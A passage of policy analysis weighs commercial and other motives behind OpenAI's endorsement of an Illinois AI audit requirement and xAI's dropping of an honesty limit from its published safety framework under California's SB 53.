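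OpenAI's support for mandatory rules is hard to classify because its critics can give a commercial explanation for almost any version of it. Calvin would have expected OpenAI to push Illinois to copy California and New York, without audits, and he was "pleasantly surprised" when it endorsed the Illinois audit requirement. The endorsement counts against the simplest commercial explanation, but it is consistent with a subtler one, that OpenAI accepted audits to calm a hostile public. Lehane told Politico that strong state rules could help reverse public opposition to AI.

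xAI's honesty limit is the only entry that neither explanation predicts. Musk's theory gave xAI every reason to tighten the limit, and such a loose one cost almost nothing to keep. One possible reason for dropping it is legal. SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, which makes a precise number risky. That would be a commercial motive of a sort, but a small one, given the law's modest penalties.
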